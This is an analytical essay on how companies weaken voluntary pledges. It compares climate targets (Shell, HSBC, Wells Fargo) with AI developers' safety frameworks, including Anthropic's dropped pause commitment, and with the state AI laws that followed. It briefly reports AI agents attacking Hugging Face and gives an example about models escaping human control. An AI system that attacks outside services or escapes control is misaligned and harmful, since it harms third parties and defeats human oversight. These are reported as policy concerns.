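In March 2024, Shell weakened its pledges to reduce its carbon intensity, the emissions for each unit of energy it sells (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). It had promised reductions of 20 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, compared with 2016. It changed the 2030 target to 15–20 per cent and dropped the 2035 target, but kept its target of net zero by 2050.

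Under the new range, Shell can say that it still aims for 20 per cent, but 15 per cent is now enough to meet the target. Volvo similarly replaced a 75 per cent cut by 2030 with one of 65–75 per cent, and called the change an "adjustment". *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) takes the Volvo example from Net Zero Tracker's records.

### The same headline with less in it

Net Zero Tracker's first analysis of backtracking, published in November 2026, found that more of the world's 50 largest listed companies were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes had come since 2024, particularly in finance and in oil and gas. Yet the same publication reports that 92 per cent of the governments and companies Net Zero Tracker follows kept the same or a similar target status from 2025 to 2026.

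Both findings can be true. The 92 per cent figure is based on the kind of target an organisation has, while the analysis of the 50 largest companies examines the target's content, including interim targets, the emissions covered and whether a commitment has become an aspiration. The samples also differ, since companies make up less than half of the 4,062 organisations tracked for the 92 per cent figure, which presumably includes cities that kept "the same status" by having no target in either year. The remaining 8 per cent is still about 325 organisations whose status changed in a single year. The overall share with a target stayed at 47 per cent because gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

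The 50 largest companies may not be typical either. Among all tracked companies with net-zero targets, 48 per cent now fully include scope 3, up from 38 per cent in 2022, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026). Many companies were therefore extending their targets while some of the largest were cutting theirs back.

HSBC shows how a target can survive while losing much of its content. Tatlow records the change to the bank's pledge on its own operations, business travel and suppliers:

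| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promise for 2030 | Net zero | A 40 per cent cut |
| Year for reaching net zero | 2030 | 2050 |
| Does HSBC have a net-zero target? | Yes | Yes |

HSBC's old pledge was to have net emissions of zero from 2030. The new one allows 60 tonnes in 2030 for every 100 tonnes the bank emitted in its baseline year. If emissions then fall in a straight line to zero in 2050, HSBC will have emitted 600 tonnes more over those twenty years than the old pledge allowed, equal to six years of emissions at the baseline rate. HSBC announced on a web page that it had "revisited" the target. It attributed the change mainly to slow progress among its suppliers, which may well be true. A count of companies with net-zero targets would be unaffected, because HSBC still has one.

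Companies can also change the baseline, the coverage or the wording. Halden Appliances, for example, promised to halve its emissions of 2 million tonnes by 2035 and reach net zero by 2050. It could make any of these changes without touching the 2050 target:

| Change to the 2035 target | Cut from today's emissions that Halden still promises |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 tonnes a year |
| A range of 40–50 per cent replaces 50 per cent | 800,000 |
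| The baseline moves to 2019, when Halden emitted 2.5 million tonnes | 750,000 |
| The target applies to emissions per machine, and sales grow by half | 500,000 |
| The target no longer covers scope 3 | 50,000 |
| Halden "aspires to" halve its emissions | None |

Dropping scope 3 removes 95 per cent of the cut Halden promised, but the company can still say that it will halve its emissions. Wells Fargo made this kind of change when it dropped its scope 3 targets, which for a bank include the emissions of the companies it finances. Tatlow found the announcement in a drop-down menu on the bank's website, under the word "discontinued".

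A company can also drop a target by replacing it with a new one. In 2017, Finnair announced that it would cut its carbon intensity to about 17 per cent below its 2013 level by 2020. According to Columbia News Service, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned that goal in 2020. Finnair had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The new targets were more ambitious, but their later deadlines also meant that it would take longer to establish whether Finnair had failed.

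### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework originally contained a promise much like BP's production cut. The first version, from September 2023, stated that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment when adequate safeguards were not ready for the next level.

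Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In its place, Anthropic divided the policy into recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of its own safety goals, and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts would review. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

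Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The industry had also not reached the consensus on risk that Anthropic had hoped for. The company argued in its announcement that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

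The argument against pausing alone has some merit. If Anthropic stopped for a year and its competitors did not, dangerous models would still exist, and a company that cares about safety would have less influence over how people build and regulate them. The pause would achieve even less if rivals were only weeks behind.

Anthropic cites competition as a reason to drop its promise to stop if safety falls behind, but it knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Such a promise is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and stopping hurts most when competitors are close. If competition is enough reason to drop the promise, the promise never covered the situation in which outsiders most needed it. Anthropic is also one of the companies setting the pace, so it is partly responsible for the competition it cites.

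Some people dispute that Anthropic ever promised to stop alone. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over an earlier essay about if-then commitments. One side pointed out that the essay discussed escape clauses and presented the commitments mainly as a route to government policy. The other replied that it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as containing an unspoken exception for when nobody else delays. Most outsiders would have read the promise without that exception, and Anthropic benefited from that reading.

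On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that it also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a binding pause.

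### Smaller revisions

Developers had weakened parts of their frameworks before. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had become vaguer or weaker over time without a clear justification. Three of these changes, with Anthropic's later one for comparison, show what happened to the text:

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion was one of four categories of risk that the framework tracked | The framework no longer tracked persuasion |
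| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place | OpenAI could release a "High" model once safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from employees with access to the systems that handle them | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop such "sophisticated insiders" |
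| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready | Anthropic would delay if it led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant |

OpenAI's changes can be interpreted in more than one way. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and other rules, which is reasonable if persuasion is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new release rule may permit much the same models as the old one, but it replaces a score with a judgement that risk is "sufficiently" low, which is harder for outsiders to check.

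The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 revision attracted more criticism than its content. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. On 22 May the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, because defending model weights against a determined employee with legitimate access is very hard. But Anthropic could have reached that conclusion at any time in the previous year and a half, rather than eight days before it had to comply.

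### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also added a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is less specific. It says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

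Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction since the beginning:

| Version | What Anthropic would do if a rival pressed ahead |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and in consultation with governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Possibly lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, while acknowledging the risk and urging the American government to regulate |
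| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise a delay only while it believes it is in the lead |

What started as an exception for emergencies became the ordinary rule within two and a half years.

Climate pledges sometimes have conditions too. Constellation Energy, an American power company, promises carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements", as Aldy and colleagues note. SBTi's "best-efforts" rule excuses a company that meets obstacles beyond its control. A condition can make a pledge more honest, because the company says in advance what would stop it from keeping the pledge. Outsiders can see whether policy support for Constellation's goal has disappeared, but they will find it much harder to check whether a rival's unreleased model has adequate safeguards.

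Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 99, 95 and 60 per cent of dangerous requests. A clause like OpenAI's could allow the two stronger companies to drop to just above 60 per cent, as long as they judged that the extra risk was small. If the weakest developer later fell to 30 per cent, the others could lower their safeguards again, and nothing in the clause would make the weakest developer improve.

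The case for such clauses also depends on the type of danger. If an attacker can already get help making a weapon from one unprotected model, a second adds little danger. With loss of control, however, each model is a separate source of danger. If two models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control with catastrophic results, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1.99 per cent, almost double. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against loss of control. It is also a poor reason for Halden to emit more, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever other manufacturers do.

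### Telling a justified revision from a retreat

Companies need to be able to revise their pledges. A manufacturer that buys a competitor has to recalculate its baseline, and an AI developer that discovers a better test should use it. Four questions help distinguish such changes from a retreat.

**Does the company cite new evidence?** The evidence should be something the company could not have known when it made the pledge, and should bear on the part that changed. Tatlow records that UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 after taking over Credit Suisse. The takeover was new and enlarged the bank, but it does not obviously explain a ten-year delay. A higher oil price is new information about what a pledge costs, but not about whether the pledge is needed to limit climate change.

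Tatlow recommends that companies that change their targets keep the old ones online, explain the changes in plain language and publicise the changes as widely as the original announcement. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about AI, because without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them.

A revised pledge should protect people at least as well as the original. A company may replace one safeguard with another, but the replacement has to address the same danger. For example, more reporting does not make up for a higher limit on emissions.

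A company that loosens a rule before it begins to bind, while the company has nothing to gain, deserves more trust than one that does so days before a model release. A climate target begins to bind when the deadline approaches or the company falls behind, and an AI framework begins to bind when a model nears a threshold.

Applied to Shell's revision of March 2024 and Anthropic's of February 2026, the questions give these answers:

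| | Shell | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Weak. Shell cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition and its own decision to sell less power to households | Partial. Anthropic cited competition and a lack of regulation, but no evidence that its models were less dangerous |
| Public record | Partial. Shell printed the old targets beside the new ones, in small print on page 49 | Mostly good. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions online |
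| Equal or better protection | No. The 2030 target fell and nothing equivalent replaced the one for 2035 | No. Reporting and outside review improved, but the duty to stop became much narrower |
| Timing | Poor. Shell was behind schedule | Poor. Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds |

Shell changed its 2030 target once it could see that it was likely to miss it, even though its deadlines were still six and eleven years away. By the end of 2023, half of the period from 2016 to 2030 had passed, and Shell had reduced its carbon intensity by 6.3 per cent, less than a third of the promised 20 per cent.

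Anthropic has been more open than Shell, but its list of versions offers marked-up comparisons only for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, not for 3.0, the most important revision. The company had rewritten the whole document, so a comparison might have been almost unreadable, but without one readers have to find for themselves what was removed. The timing is less clear-cut than in May 2025. In the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier in February, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to show that a model was still below certain thresholds, but it had not announced that one had been crossed.

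Both revisions were retreats by this test, though a retreat can still be the right decision. If Anthropic is correct that pausing alone would leave the world less safe, it was right to withdraw its promise. But regulators and customers can then no longer count that promise as a protection. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which began on 30 November 2026, was voluntary, and the company can end it at its own discretion.

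## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding law or hold it off?

A law could stop a company from weakening or dropping its pledge. Supporters of voluntary pledges often hope the pledges will lead to such a law, while critics suspect that companies make them to avoid one. Climate policy offers examples of both.

### The conveyor belt

*Governing net zero* (Hale, 2021) calls the hoped-for path from voluntary pledges to binding law a "conveyor belt". Hale's longer version, *The Net-Zero Governance Conveyor Belt* (Kleinman Center, 2022), describes four stages. Voluntary groups such as SBTi work out what a good pledge looks like. Campaigns such as Race to Zero press these groups to agree on the stricter rules. Standards bodies such as ISO turn the result into a text that companies anywhere can use, and governments make it compulsory. Voluntary groups can set strict rules because only willing companies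 join. Compelling the rest takes a government, which can go only as far as its politics allow. Hale helped run part of this system as co-chair of the expert group that reviewed applicants to Race to Zero.

*A “Conveyor Belt” From International Standards to Domestic Regulation?* (Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues, 2026) explains why a government might copy a voluntary standard. Officials new to a technical problem can borrow a finished text instead of writing their own. Ministers gain prestige from adopting a respected international standard, and campaigners can demand something specific. Companies that sell in many countries would also rather follow one rule than several, so Halden Appliances might lobby for the standard at home once Brazil requires it. The researchers expect these mechanisms to work only if the available standards are much the same.

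In his 2023 memo, Hale also described when the belt would fail. No rule gets written if neither officials nor companies want one. Officials who oppose climate policy may block private rules, as Republican attorneys general tried to do with the banking alliance. Companies that oppose a law may write a weaker private rule first and present it as a reason not to legislate. Hale's example is an initiative in which large oil companies promise to invest in carbon capture and reduce flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at wells. The industry has often cited the initiative as proof that it can deal with climate change without regulation.

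Voluntary schemes can also hinder laws unintentionally. In India, activists complained that Rugmark, a label for rugs made without child labour, offered an alternative to state enforcement and so might undermine efforts to strengthen the country's labour laws. Hale and colleagues cite this case and a survey experiment that found a similar effect.

Even when a voluntary rule leads to binding law, the law may be weaker than the rule. Companies can ignore a voluntary rule they dislike, but they have a reason to fight a bill. Hale therefore expects compulsory rules to be of lower quality on average, and warns that bad regulation may be worse than none.

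Courts can also make a voluntary rule binding. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions faster, citing, among other sources, a summary of Race to Zero's consultations on good practice. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024.

### From a questionnaire to a legal duty

Hale's main example is climate reporting. In 2000 a small non-profit, now called CDP, began asking companies to report their emissions and climate policies. By 2025 more than 23,000 organisations were responding to its requests. In 2015 the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended how companies should report the risks climate change posed to their business. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a private body,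 built these recommendations into a global standard that also requires companies to report scope 3 emissions.

Governments then made reporting compulsory. France began in 2016. In 2021 Britain became the first G20 country to require its largest companies to follow the TCFD recommendations. In 2023 Brazil became the first country to mandate reports based on the ISSB standards, starting in January 2026 for listed companies. By 2025, 36 jurisdictions with over 60 per cent of the world's economy had adopted, were adopting or were otherwise using the ISSB standards.

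Hale and colleagues tested the conveyor belt hypothesis by comparing climate reporting rules with rules on carbon credits. Reporting standards had converged, while more than ten major crediting schemes with different criteria were competing for customers. In each area, they checked whether five jurisdictions' rules included three demanding features and whether those features were compulsory. For reporting, the features were disclosure of climate risks, targets or plans, and scope 3 emissions.

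| Jurisdiction | Rank on an index of climate policy | Reporting rules | Carbon credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6 | Compulsory on all three features | Voluntary |
| European Union | 17 | Compulsory on all three features | Compulsory on some features |
| Brazil | 28 | Compulsory on all three features | Compulsory on some features |
| China | 55 | Compulsory on all three features | Compulsory on some features |
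| United States | 57 | None | Voluntary |

China's reporting rules are not much closer to those of the United States than to those of Britain, as they should be if domestic politics explained everything. This suggests that a shared standard can raise the quality of a country's rules. Britain's rules on carbon credits are weaker than China's, which also doesn't fit the ranking that domestic politics would predict. The researchers attribute this to each country's particular interests in the credit market. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the index is less useful for judging what domestic politics would have produced without a standard.

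The researchers acknowledge two other problems. Whatever persuaded governments to agree on a reporting standard may also have persuaded them to pass laws. The second problem is that governments may have found reporting easier to regulate because it is, at least in theory, a procedural duty, while rules on credits determine what a company may sell or claim.

### Climate reporting law in late 2026

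The retreat since 2024 has been greatest in the United States. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a climate reporting rule that already left out scope 3. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and in March 2025, under the Trump administration, the SEC announced that it would stop defending the rule. Hale and colleagues count the United States as having no national rule.

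California has partly filled the gap with two laws passed in 2023. One requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions in all three scopes, starting with scopes 1 and 2 in 2026. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the climate-risk law while it considered a challenge from business groups, but let the emissions law go ahead.

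The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive had gone furthest. It would have covered an estimated 50,000 companies, compared with about 3,000 under the abandoned American rule, and it required companies to report the harm they do to society and the environment as well as the risks they face. But the EU postponed the requirements for many companies, and in December 2025 its negotiators agreed to limit them to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above 450 million euros, which excludes most of the original 50,000.

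Hale, Lecavalier and Gupta, in *A 'Conveyor Belt' From International Standards to Domestic Regulation?*, a short summary of the 2026 study, argue that the EU and Canada delayed their rules and narrowed their coverage without moving their content away from the international standard. This is true of what a company must report, but the same EU deal also abolished a separate duty, under a different directive, for very large companies to adopt a climate transition plan.

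Elsewhere, governments are still adding rules. Trellis' *Voluntary climate action isn't so voluntary anymore* reports that three quarters of the climate policies adopted between 2024 and 2025 came from outside Europe and North America, and that corporate reporting is one of the fastest-growing areas of climate policy.

Reporting is the main part of voluntary climate action that has become law. These laws can require a company to publish its emissions and any target it has, but they generally don't require it to adopt a net-zero target or fine it for missing one. A 2022 United States proposal went further and would have required any company with federal contracts worth more than 50 million dollars a year to set an emissions target through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). The government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

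### Does compulsory reporting cut emissions?

Two studies suggest that mandatory disclosure modestly reduces emissions. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They compared British companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe before and after the rule, using records from the European carbon market rather than the companies' own reports. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

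In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) found a similar effect in the United States, where large industrial sites have had to report their emissions to the government since 2010. The sites cut emissions by 7.9 per cent after the government published the data. The evidence suggests that managers compared their sites' figures with competitors' and found room to improve.

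These results are more encouraging than most findings on voluntary targets, perhaps because companies can't opt out. But both studies cover only emissions from companies' own sites. Cutting Halden's scope 1 emissions by 8 per cent would save 3,200 tonnes a year, or 0.16 per cent of its total emissions. The studies also measure how companies responded to a new requirement when they still had cheap improvements to make, so a stricter version of the same rule may achieve less.

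Tomar's explanation is that publishing emissions helped because managers could compare one number across many sites, and this may be the more useful finding for AI. Developers might also pick up good practices by reading each other's safety frameworks, but they have no such number to compare.

### AI frameworks enter the law

AI safety frameworks became legally required much faster than climate reporting did. CDP had been collecting reports for 16 years when France made reporting mandatory, whereas California passed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published the first framework.

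The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which became law the same year, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act leaves most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria, and can use this to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

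California's first attempt at a binding law failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In July 2025, Wiener announced that a new bill, SB 53, would follow their recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

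California and New York both dropped requirements for outside verification from their AI safety bills. According to CSIS, the July version of SB 53 required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Under the law, developers only have to say whether they used one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act also required an outside audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), this clause disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

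Illinois kept its audit requirement. From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It must also publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.

The five texts ask different things of a developer:

| | Is a framework required? | Who decides what it says? | Outside check | Penalty |
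|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, but only as a promise | The company, under broad headings | None, but the company explains what part outsiders play | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign | The Code sets detailed measures, and the company fills them in | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
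| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | The law lists topics, and the company decides the substance | None | Up to 1 million dollars for each violation, including breaches of the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | As in California | None | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, framework and audit from January 2028 | Yes | As in California | Yearly audit of compliance | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million |

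The exceptions in the EU Code are wide. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Evaluators under the Code test the model, whereas the auditors in Illinois will check the company.

The main duties in the three state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, with thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than 1 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The laws make safety frameworks compulsory, but each company still makes the most important judgements in its own framework, namely which abilities would bring a model close to causing such a disaster and which safeguards would be enough.

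*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The reason is probably how the law defines a critical safety incident. In the Illinois law, which borrows heavily from California's, theft of a model's weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. But stolen data and hacked servers can be serious warnings long before anyone is hurt.

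### The Illinois audit

An audit in Illinois will resemble the voluntary compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed, except that a developer can't decline it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The report must describe every important departure from the law, the developer's explanation and the auditor's recommendations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

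The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is a weakness, since auditors there reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI researchers rarely have experience with formal audits.

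California and New York have no comparable check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which matters more when nobody inspects the company. The final version of RAISE has no audit requirement and, according to CSIS, no whistleblower protection.

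### Did voluntary frameworks help or weaken these laws?

Voluntary AI safety frameworks appear to have led to binding law. Companies wrote frameworks, governments persuaded more companies to promise them in Seoul, and legislators then made them compulsory. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. Legislators who wanted to require frameworks could point to a dozen existing ones, so companies could hardly argue that they were impossible to write.

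But the order of events doesn't show that the frameworks caused the laws. CSIS thinks the voluntary and legal texts developed together because many of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the California report and the Code. The same few companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction.

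CSIS also found that the American bills with the heaviest requirements failed, while milder ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This finding supports both sides. Without the frameworks, legislators might have passed nothing, since even the mild bills met resistance, or they might have insisted on something stronger because they had no easy compromise. The frameworks can't have been the main obstacle to SB 1047, because only a few companies had published them when the bill failed in September 2024. The outside audits are better evidence that the compromise weakened the laws, because legislators removed them from both bills that passed.

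AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the milder laws, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a reasonable argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute, but a less convincing one against audits, because a requirement that somebody check the company's conduct does not go out of date when the models improve.

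By the time most governments required climate reports, the TCFD had spent years turning scattered practices into a single text that no reporting company controlled and that governments could copy into law. AI has no equally settled standard. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) observes that the public bodies expected to set standards for AI regulation have mostly not done so. The EU Code partly serves as one for companies that sign it. American states have instead written laws that refer to each company's own safety framework.

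Coherence therefore means something different in the two fields. AI laws agree that a company should have a framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them, but they share no method for deciding when a risk is too high. If Hale and colleagues are right that the "conveyor belt" from voluntary pledges to law carries whatever people put on it, AI pledges have given the law a good procedure with little substance.

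### Using a mild law to block a stronger one

Companies can use private rules to keep a law away, as Hale warned, and they can use a moderate law to keep away a stricter one. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for regulating advanced AI in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules (pre-emption).

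The proposal has advantages. It would give every American the same protection and companies one set of rules, and it would extend the Illinois audit nationwide if Congress kept it. But states have made most of the progress so far, with each law borrowing from the last. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which Illinois added audits. A federal law that froze the rules in 2026 would have prevented states from making the next addition.

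Congress had passed none of its own proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the company's own judgement. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would presumably go on setting most of their own. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, making the government's view decisive regardless of the company's framework. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, so a developer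 could be liable without having broken any promise.

California has also kept legislating, and so far SB 53 has worked more as a first step toward stricter law than as a limit on it. On 7 December 2026, its legislators introduced several bills, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. If that proposal passes, California will have restored, in a stronger form, the outside check it removed in 2025.

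On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not an American citizen. This was the most forceful intervention of the year, and it neither grew out of voluntary pledges nor required a safety framework. An alarmed government can use powers it already has, and companies that resisted legislation may face orders that are harder to predict than the law would have been.

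### Greenhushing

Companies have a reason to promise less if they can be punished for what they have promised. "Greenhushing" is the practice of keeping quiet about climate targets or environmental work to avoid criticism or lawsuits. In 2022 South Pole, a consultancy that also sells carbon credits, surveyed about 1,200 large companies and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them.

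Companies' silence about their climate targets is hard to measure, because a company that says nothing may be hiding a target or may not have one. But some cases are clear. In June 2024 Canada tightened its competition law to require companies to have proper evidence for environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers with a net-zero pledge, responded by removing nearly everything from its website. If its claims were misleading, the public lost nothing of value, but the removal also made it harder for outsiders to compare the group's conduct with its promises.

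Greenwashing lawsuits can also change the wording of a pledge. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. The following month the American arm of the meat company JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, who had argued that the company had no viable plan to keep its promise of net zero by 2040. Under the settlement, JBS has to describe net zero as a goal or ambition instead of a pledge, which is more honest but leaves outsiders with no commitment to enforce.

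Lawyers' warnings similarly led SBTi to drop its plan for a public net-zero commitment. In all these cases, liability removed or softened claims that companies could not support, but it did not make them adopt better plans. Liability for false statements discourages empty promises, but it may also discourage companies with sincere commitments from stating them precisely.

### The price of a precise framework

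Large AI developers can't go silent in the same way, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework, but they can make it vague. Specific commitments carry more legal risk. If a developer promises to test its models every three months and finishes one round three days late, as Anthropic once did, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. If the developer had promised testing "at appropriate intervals", the same delay would probably break no rule.

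Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. This could make companies' lawyers cautious even about trivial lapses that a court would excuse. The million-dollar fine is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest company the law covers, which takes in 500 million dollars a year. A public ruling that a developer broke its own safety rules would probably cost it more, by encouraging other lawsuits and worrying customers.

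An early dispute under SB 53 showed how ambiguity can protect a company. The Midas Project argued in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI might have broken the new Californian law as well as its own framework. OpenAI's defence relied on wording that the company itself called ambiguous. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that a clearer text would have given OpenAI less room to defend itself, whichever reading was right.

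Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite appears to fit the same pattern, since it took effect less than two months after SB 53 came into force and turned several commitments into recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the lack of regulation, not to the risk of fines. OpenAI and Anthropic had also weakened parts of their frameworks in the spring of 2025, before SB 53 became law, so companies have other reasons to loosen their promises.

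The Future of Life Institute, however, observed that leading developers' frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached. But a framework can become fuller and vaguer at the same time. A company has a reason to write something about every topic the law lists, but it also has a reason to write "may" instead of "will" if it can be fined for breaking its own framework. A count of topics would therefore show an improvement even if the frameworks contained fewer firm commitments.

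Researchers could separate these effects by starting from the scores that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. They could score the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria, counting new topics separately from firm promises. If liability is making companies vaguer, firm promises should have declined more at developers the law covers than at those below its revenue threshold. With so few companies, the result would be suggestive at best, but it would be better than inferring a company's motives from a single revision.

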